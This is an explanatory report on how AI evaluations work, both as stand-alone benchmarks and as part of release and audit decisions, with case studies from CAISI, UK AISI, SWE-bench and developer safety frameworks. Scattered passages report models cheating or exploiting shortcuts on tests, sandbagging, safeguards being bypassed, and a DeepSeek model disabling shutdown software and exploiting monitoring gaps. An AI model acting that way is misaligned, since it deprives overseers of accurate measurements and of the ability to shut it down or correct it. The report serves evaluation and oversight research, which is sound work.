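# AI evaluations as stand-alone tests and as parts of release and audit processes

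## What separates a stand-alone test from one that is part of a process

An AI evaluation is a test or measurement of an AI model or a product built on one. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions or a faulty program to repair, then score its output and report the result. Developers, government institutes, universities and independent organisations all run evaluations. Many are stand-alone, meaning that the score appears in a paper or a public ranking and nobody has committed in advance to act on it. An integrated evaluation informs a specific decision identified in advance, such as whether a company releases a model, which safeguards it adds first, or whether an auditor accepts the company's claims about the model's risks. Both kinds can use the same tasks and scoring.

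### Basic terms

A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare models. Red teaming is open-ended. People, or programs working for them, try to make a system fail or misbehave, and they change tactics as they learn what works. A benchmark usually yields an average over its tasks, whereas a red team looks for the worst case, so one successful attack counts as a finding even after a hundred failed attempts.

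Writers use these terms in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "evals" most often means benchmarks in industry, but some safety discussions also use the word for red teaming and studies of human users. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks for a model. A footnote adds that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

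Two published distinctions are more useful because both place the test inside something larger. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a "particular test or measurement within an assessment". An assessment is a broader judgment about whether evidence supports a claim, and the evidence may include documents, interviews and a review of the company's procedures as well as test data. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluations with audits. It describes an audit as a formalised process that an organisation carries out systematically, and an evaluation as the underlying procedure, such as a benchmark run, a red-teaming exercise or a study of how much a model helps its users. An evaluation can take place inside or outside the company, before or after release. *Audit Cards* also calls this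 procedure an "assessment", but this report uses that word in OpenAI's broader sense.

An audit is a formal check of claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) adds that the process must be independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assurance levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusion warrants. An organisation can test a company's models without auditing the company. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, explained after some confusion that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*).

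Developers publish two documents that matter throughout this report, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a policy that names the risks a developer tests for and the steps it takes when a model reaches a threshold. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that internal teams typically carry out assessments in two stages, one for the model's capabilities and one for the mitigations. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards.

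### Five questions about a test

To tell whether a test is stand-alone or part of a process, a reader usually has to look beyond its tasks to the arrangements around it, most importantly who must act on the result. Thousands of people may read a ranking without any of them having to respond, while a release process has a person or committee whose job is to respond. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports that France's institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited resources to settle first which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If no possible score would change the next step, the test is not part of the decision, even if the company displays it prominently.

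Another difference is whether anyone decided before the test how to act on its result. A developer that has committed to extra safeguards at a score of 60 has less room to explain away a 62 than one that decides after seeing the score. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model. This constrains how testers measure but does not oblige anyone to act on the result, so a stand-alone study can be preregistered too. Rules for acting also vary in strictness. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests naming some failures as unacceptable however rarely they occur, which the developer must fix and retest until they are gone. Where an absolute line is hard to defend, it suggests comparing the system with its earlier version, human performance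 or similar products, which leaves more to judgment.

A test can delay a model's release only if it is run beforehand. After release, it can at best lead to a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal. But early testers may have worked on a checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) that differs from the version customers get. Staufer and colleagues therefore want reports to state when a finding expires, for example after substantial further training or a change in the system's components.

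The tester's access matters as much. A member of the public usually tests a model with its safeguards on and has a modest budget. The developer's staff can remove the safeguards, read records of the model's intermediate reasoning and use far more computing power. OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

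An embedded assessment is one carried out by outsiders who have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR has moved some way in this direction, with access to internal models and selected non-public information at four companies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Current writing also uses "embedded" much more loosely. For example, Staufer and colleagues describe evaluations as always embedded in a social and political context, which is true of every test. Here "embedded" refers only to assessments by outsiders with employee-like access, and a test that informs a decision is called "integrated".

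The last difference is in what gets recorded. An entry in a ranking may consist of a model's name and a number. OpenAI wants reports to include the claim under test, the exact system, the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and other machinery through which the model works), the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and the checks for misleading results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, stresses the evaluator's intent, because readers need it to judge what the result can be used for. Staufer and colleagues would add who the auditors were, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work, details that most of the reports they surveyed left out. All this would improve a stand-alone study too, but an evaluation that is part of a process also needs a record of what the responsible people decided and why.

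These differences are matters of degree, and a test can be close to stand-alone in some respects and close to part of a process in others. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has opened a programme that tests models from volunteers on hidden data in a closed environment. Its controls are stricter than those of many public benchmarks, but taking part does not commit anyone to a release decision. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from the company Scale AI, has a more definite audience, since it is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a benchmark becomes an integrated evaluation once an agency ties a decision to the scores. An evaluation can also move in the other direction if a company writes a threshold into its safety framework but lets an executive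 waive it so often that the test informs no decisions.

### An invented example: one score in three places

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores 62 out of 100 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test consists of 100 descriptions of failed biology experiments, each with one correct diagnosis. Legitimate researchers need this skill every day. Someone trying to produce a dangerous pathogen would also need it, and a model that has the skill could help them if they lack it.

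In a public ranking, the model's score of 62 falls between one rival's 58 and another's 67. For the comparison to be fair, all three models must face the same tasks and scoring under the same budget. Even then, the gaps are small relative to the uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample of problems of this kind, the standard error of the score is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 52 to 72. NIST tried one family of statistical models on results from 22 leading language models and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A laboratory manager might choose the model that scored 67, and a biosecurity official might worry about it for the same reason. Neither has to act on the ranking, and a score of 60 has no special meaning in it.

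Suppose the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release for any model that scores 60 or more. If a model scores 62, the release review committee must add the safeguards or hold the model back. The rule applies even though 62 is statistically hard to tell from 60. That was just as true when the company chose the rule, and if it wanted a margin for error, it should have included one.

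The review also requires a different way of testing. The committee needs to know what a capable and determined user could get out of this model, so testing all models under identical conditions is of little use to it. If better tools and more attempts raise the score to 71, 71 is the relevant figure. Corrections can also lower the score. If the transcripts show that the model looked up five of its correct answers online, only 57 successes remain, and the committee has to decide whether a real misuser could look them up too. In one case reported by OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts.

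An auditor now checks the company's public claim that "this model is below the threshold". *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, separates checks of a company's own claims from tests against independent criteria. It notes that claim checks lend themselves to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law often provides remedies when a commercial claim is false. The score of 62 is above the threshold of 60, but the company produces its own run, which scored 57. The auditor finds that the company tested the model with safeguards on and counted every refusal as a wrong answer, while the 62 came from the same model without safeguards. Which version the threshold applies to depends on the framework's wording. If the threshold refers to the score of the model without safeguards, the claim is false. If it refers to the model's underlying ability on problems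 of this kind, the 62 leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't quite refute it, given the width of the interval.

A low score would have been harder for the auditor to use. If both runs had scored 55, the claim might still have been wrong, because a poor harness, a small budget or deliberate underperformance by the model can hide an ability. Anyone who wants to show that a model cannot do something has to show how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. The ranking does not require this evidence, because its readers only want to know how the models did under the stated conditions.

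### Company, model and application

The auditor in the example examined a model. Mökander and colleagues propose also auditing the company behind the model and the applications built on it, and they argue that the three audits provide effective assurance only when combined.

A governance audit examines the company's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. Auditors need privileged access to staff, facilities and documents, and they use records, including system cards, to reconstruct how the model was developed. Their full report goes to the company's managers and directors and usually stays private. It may recommend actions, but the company remains responsible for taking them. In the invented case, a governance auditor would want to know who chose 60 as the threshold, who can waive it, and whether the committee saw the 62 before or after the company announced a launch date.

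A model audit takes place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model for a particular product. It covers the model's capabilities and limitations, including performance on varied tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, the risk of leaking training data, and truthfulness. Benchmarks belong mainly at this stage. The results can lead the developer to retrain the model and can shape the licence terms for other companies that build on it. Model audits overlap with governance audits. How a company gathers its training data is an organisational matter, but biases in the data appear in the model, so both audits have reason to examine them.

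An application audit follows a finished product over time and checks whether its purpose and effects are lawful and ethical. A model's score may be a poor guide to how the product performs. Singapore AISI warns that a model with strong benchmark results can still fail once a company adds its own data, filters and search tools, and that the failures take a different form. For example, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, whereas a general model may invent a historical fact. A laboratory assistant built on the model in the example might score well above 62 with a good search tool, or close to zero behind a filter that blocks biology questions, so the product's auditor would have to run the test again.

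## How stand-alone tests are run and what their scores can show

Anyone who can use a model can test it and publish the result. A graduate student and a government institute take much the same steps, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) documents them in enough detail to follow one by one. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models. (NIST's newest notices call it CAISSI.) Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model. It published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines.

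### From a question to a published score

The testers first decide what to measure. CAISI chose the model's general capabilities, its hacking ability, its safeguards against misuse and its resistance to hijacking, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email or document trick an AI agent into working for the attacker. The testers must then turn each thing they want to measure into a set of tasks with a scoring rule.

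Testers can take tasks from existing material or write their own. Using existing material takes less work, but a model may have seen it in training. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI wrote its own benchmark, PortBench, and keeps it private. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

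The next step is to decide on the test setup. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simple loop. On PortBench, it limited them to a million tokens per task, counting each output token in full and each input token as a small fraction of one. On ExploitBench, it allowed 300 messages per task. Small setup choices can affect scores. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

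CAISI then downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. To rule out configuration mistakes, CAISI first reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published. Scoring was mostly automatic. On some benchmarks, a program compared the answer with a key or ran tests on the code, while on others a second AI model graded the answers.

Each benchmark has its own scale, so CAISI combines them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI finds the values that best fit the observed successes and failures, then rescales them so that a 200-point increase in ability corresponds to about three times the odds of success. In its May evaluation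 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) scored it at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill.

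Evaluators also choose what to publish. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek V4 did badly, but it can still leave out whole subjects. According to NIST's page on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported in late 2025 that the model censored heavily in Chinese but fairly little in English, Spanish and Arabic. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI no longer publishes results on how Chinese models manipulate their output.

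### Universities, rankings and governments

Academic benchmarks usually begin as a paper with a public set of tasks. In SWE-bench, one of the best known, a model has to repair faults that users reported in real software projects. After the paper is published, most of the scores people quote come from the models' developers. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) considered the SWE-bench team's own run of the current models worth reporting because the official ranking seldom changes and people otherwise rely on developers' announcements.

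Independent organisations publish more regular rankings. Artificial Analysis, a commercial firm, combines several tests into an overall index. In its October 2026 ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came fourth, three points behind the best American model, according to the South Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). In the firm's separate cybersecurity ranking, a DeepSeek model came second overall and first among open models, so a buyer who looked only at the overall index could choose the wrong model for security work. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests every model on its public dashboard with the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the exact prompt, tools and token limits behind its scores.

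Governments test released models mainly because of national security. CAISI has concentrated on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security counts five CAISI reports on them since January 2025. CAISI's latest, published on 17 September 2026, covers the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. UK AISI says it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

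### What outside testers can establish

The developer of a released model cannot stop an outsider from publishing an unwelcome result. DeepSeek's technical report placed V4 Pro about level with American models then two months old. CAISI, using benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's figures may still be accurate. CAISI reproduced one of them, and V4 Pro did nearly as well as the leading models on the public science and mathematics tests. It fell behind on the private programming test, abstract reasoning and hacking puzzles, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

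Other people can also repeat a test or approach the same question differently. Four organisations' tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability were published within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. The testers were the American and Japanese institutes, the security company Irregular, and Anthropic, which sells competing models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. A competitor has an obvious interest in such a result. However, no single tester's motives can explain why two governments reached similar conclusions about the model's hacking ability.

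Outsiders can test for harms on which the developer has reported nothing, and can publish unfavourable findings that the developer has little commercial reason to advertise. Z.ai published results for GLM-5.2 on programming but none on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's assessment was the first public evidence from either organisation on those three subjects. Some of it was favourable, as none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. A Chinese AI safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model in October and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

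### One model, several scores

In the invented example of the laboratory test, better tools and more attempts raised a model's score from 62 to 71. The rival scored 67 without that help, so the only fair comparison is with the 62, which puts the model five points behind. Using the 71 would put it four points ahead.

A change in test setup can also look like progress in the models. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, on a widely used version of SWE-bench, records that Epoch upgraded its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly when Epoch retested the same models, and its default graph now omits the older results. If the graph joined old and new results in one line, the models would seem to have improved suddenly. CAISI notes that its scores on the same benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools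 and token budgets.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may be calculated differently. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's page for the model, describes running ExploitBench through Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, over three revisions and crediting a task with every capability the model achieved in any of them. CAISI used its own version of the benchmark and counted the share of all available capabilities that a model achieved. If a model achieves a capability in only one of three revisions, Z.ai's rule gives full credit, whereas an average would give a third. CAISI's own figures for the same model also differ. Its July assessment put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it at 24%. The standard error covers only chance variation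 within one way of running the test, so it understates the total uncertainty.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench builds each task from a bug that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model sees the bug report and the old code, and must change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a proper repair, while others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For well over a year developers quoted their models' scores on it in release announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised others to do the same. It gives its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

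One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One task accepted only repairs containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the fault report. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the report had not requested. One report described a single mathematical error, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

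The 59.4% refers only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If a model could pass none of the 82, its score could not exceed 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave 2.7 points of room for improvement rather than 19.1. Yet in July 2026 CAISI recorded 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Differences in scoring, lucky guesses at what the tests required, and memorization may each explain some of the excess.

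OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test's tasks or answers. The software projects behind SWE-bench are public, as are their fixes and release notes, and AI developers train models on such material. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the bug report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail from its training data, the approximate software version that had introduced the option.

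To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Another model judged how much task-specific information the three revealed, and a further check made sure GPT-5 had not given them the answer. All three models could reproduce an original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points exposure added to the models' scores. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it published no corrected scores.

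A private test gives a rough idea of how much contamination might inflate a score. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%, a gap of less than six points. On the private PortBench, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Contamination or heavy practice on tasks like those in SWE-bench could explain the wider gap, but GLM-5.2 might also be worse at translating programs than at repairing them.

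OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined those tasks too, using AI agents and five engineers for each suspicious task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while the engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

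Even on the lower count, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth nearly eight points or more. This can happen when tests are too lenient and an incomplete repair passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found this to be the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so neither checked the new feature. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it examined. Datacurve has a rival benchmark and gains if people distrust SWE-Bench Pro, but its figure is close to OpenAI's.

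A model can also find the answer while taking the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes how Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to get some correct answers in a hacking evaluation. Epoch AI guards against this by cutting off network access and deleting the part of each project's history that comes after the fault report, but neither step prevents a model from using solutions it already remembers.

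These faults can influence release decisions as well as public rankings, because OpenAI treats tracking programming ability as an important part of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

SWE-bench has had far more scrutiny than most benchmarks. To see how typical its problems are, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a system that inspects benchmarks task by task. They took the common benchmarks from the release reports of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and added benchmarks from papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The collection has 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, and excludes benchmarks without a checkable right answer.

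In the system's first stage, an AI agent gathers the files for a task: the instructions, the reference answer, the grading program and any software environment. In the second, another agent looks for faults in the instructions, the environment or the scoring, and must cite the file that supports each finding. It rates a fault as major if it makes the task unsolvable, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it. Usually this second agent only reads the files. For some benchmarks it also reads records of models attempting the tasks, which exposes faults that appear only when the software runs.

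Using only the files, the system found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2%, followed by programming at 14.1%. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, at 42.2%, with medicine slightly lower. About half of the problems in the safety group were in the scoring, which often depends on an AI grader or a complicated marking scheme. It is harder for a program to judge whether a reply is harmful than to check the answer to a mathematics problem, which is usually a single number.

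An AI system produced these figures, so their accuracy depends on how often it was right. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, the share of tasks with major faults would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. This correction is rough because the checked findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks and the system also misses faults. Wang and colleagues compared the system's findings with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently repaired. The system found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

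Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. Part of the rise could be misleading, because an auditor that sees models fail may be quicker to call a task faulty, and dropping hard tasks raises any average. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against this explanation for the faults their system found only by reading the records of attempts. The change in ranking is worth taking seriously because dropping tasks that every model failed would raise all the scores without changing the order.

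### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark whose tasks are secret and free of errors can still mislead if it doesn't measure the ability or property that its name suggests. Researchers call this a question of construct validity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 100 critical studies, includes it among the recurring problems. The review defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that people take to represent some task or ability, which is an assumption that somebody has to justify.

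CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards show that two plausible measures can give very different results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking and gave each a plainly malicious purpose, because many hacking questions also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a known trick for getting round refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working attacks without any stated criminal purpose. A tester who used only the 30 requests could have published a good score for "cyber safeguards", even though a real attacker has no reason to state a criminal purpose.

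The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, included a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately included a workable attack path. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access. They give their overall estimate of its hacking ability a wider margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

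Sometimes a benchmark's name is too broad. The original SWE-bench tests software engineering only on Python projects, and Willison's breakdown shows that 850 of its 2,294 tasks (37%) come from one project, the web framework Django. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as an improvement in safety, which critics call "safetywashing". Eriksson and colleagues also discuss models trained to underperform on tests, for which a low score on a dangerous ability would be falsely reassuring.

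### The limits of testing from outside

Most outsiders can test only what customers can buy. If a closed model refuses a hacking task, they may be unable to tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the attempt. They also don't see earlier checkpoints or the stronger models a developer keeps for internal use. Governments can sometimes get more access, depending on the company. CAISI, for example, measured the capabilities of several American models with some of their safeguards switched off.

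Open weights remove some of these obstacles, since testers can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like. They still don't get the training data, so they have to infer contamination from what the model produces. Their copy may also differ from the product most people use. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service and warns that results there may differ, especially for security and safeguards.

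Publishing a test result does not oblige anyone to act on it. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model once people have downloaded them. The institutes could warn the public but had set no condition that Moonshot had to meet before the release. CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 would build attacks on 8 July. Five weeks later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking and had safeguards that Fasano and colleagues found easy to bypass. Z.ai may have read the July assessment and disagreed with it, or never considered it, and was not required to respond to CAISI.

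## How developers use evaluations to decide on a release

Many developers, unlike Z.ai, have promised in their safety frameworks to act on the results of their own tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight do both.

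Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version of the year. OpenAI works from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to match its practices to Californian and European law, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

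### From a danger to a threshold

Each framework starts from threat models, accounts of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm or how the model could cause it by itself. The developer then identifies the ability that the harm would require. The three companies set similar thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Google DeepMind asks whether the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

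The companies differ more in which dangers they list. Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through terms of service and monitoring, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has a threshold for hacking. Anthropic's current policy has none, but its products do have safeguards against hacking. A developer can still test for a danger it doesn't list, but no rule then determines what happens next.

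Unlike the invented company, which had to act at 60 out of 100, none of these three companies defines its biological threshold as a score. Someone at each company has to choose tests to represent "meaningful help" and decide which results would count. Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. METR found that two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores.

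Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress happening in one, and the automation of research is a plausible main cause. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double speed would have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This quantity is fairly clear, but it describes the pace of AI progress over time, which no test of a single model can measure.

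### Testing before the release date

A large developer trains many models and cannot examine all of them thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how its members choose. Some exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless the model specialises in a worrying area such as biological sequences. Some also track indicators that are easy to measure during training, including benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Staff can compute perplexity on scientific papers before the model is ready to answer questions. A sudden improvement or an unexpectedly poor result is a reason to test that checkpoint more closely. A poor result may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

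Developers need to do serious testing earlier for some dangers than for others. A novice cannot get help with a weapon from an unreleased model, so tests for that risk can wait until training is nearly over. A model that might act harmfully by itself, or that a hostile state might steal, can be dangerous during training or internal use, so tests for those risks have to happen earlier.

For models that need a full assessment, the method that requires the least work is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model the company already considers safe, the company can reasonably stop there. Most of this work is automatic and takes days. In a more demanding "bottleneck" assessment, experts identify a skill that an attack would require and novices lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, and testers check whether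 the model can supply it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold.

The most realistic method is to simulate a large part of the attack. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources, and the testers compare the groups. These trials are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. The trials can also overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

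Refusals interfere with all these tests. Many developers therefore keep a version of the model that rarely refuses and may train it further on the dangerous subject. Their testers add tools, better prompts and more computing power until they roughly match what a realistic attacker could do. Some developers test a checkpoint close to the final model and use automatic measures to check that later changes are small, but the Forum does not yet consider those techniques reliable.

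Developers do not always meet their own standard. A review of Anthropic's first year under the policy, posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation. Testers had not always let the model reason step by step, or make several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk that it had badly underestimated its models to be low.

### What it takes to rule a danger out

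One success under fair conditions shows that a model can do a task, but developers need a further argument to conclude from a failure that it cannot. The developer reasons that an attacker would need a certain skill from the model, and that the model cannot provide it because testers tried hard to draw it out and failed. The attacker may not need that skill, however, or the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The testers may also have failed by chance, which is the only one of these errors that statistics can address.

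If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with n failures at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

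If a model fails 60 times out of 60, the upper bound on its success rate is 3/60, or 5%. A developer who reports "no successes" has therefore not ruled out a success rate of one in 20. An attacker who made 60 attempts with a model that succeeds that often would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Whether this matters depends on the task. Someone looking for a software flaw can try thousands of times and knows at once when an attack has worked, whereas someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks on each failure. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. That is feasible for an automatic hacking test but not for a trial with human novices. With ten participants and no successes, the exact upper bound is 26%.

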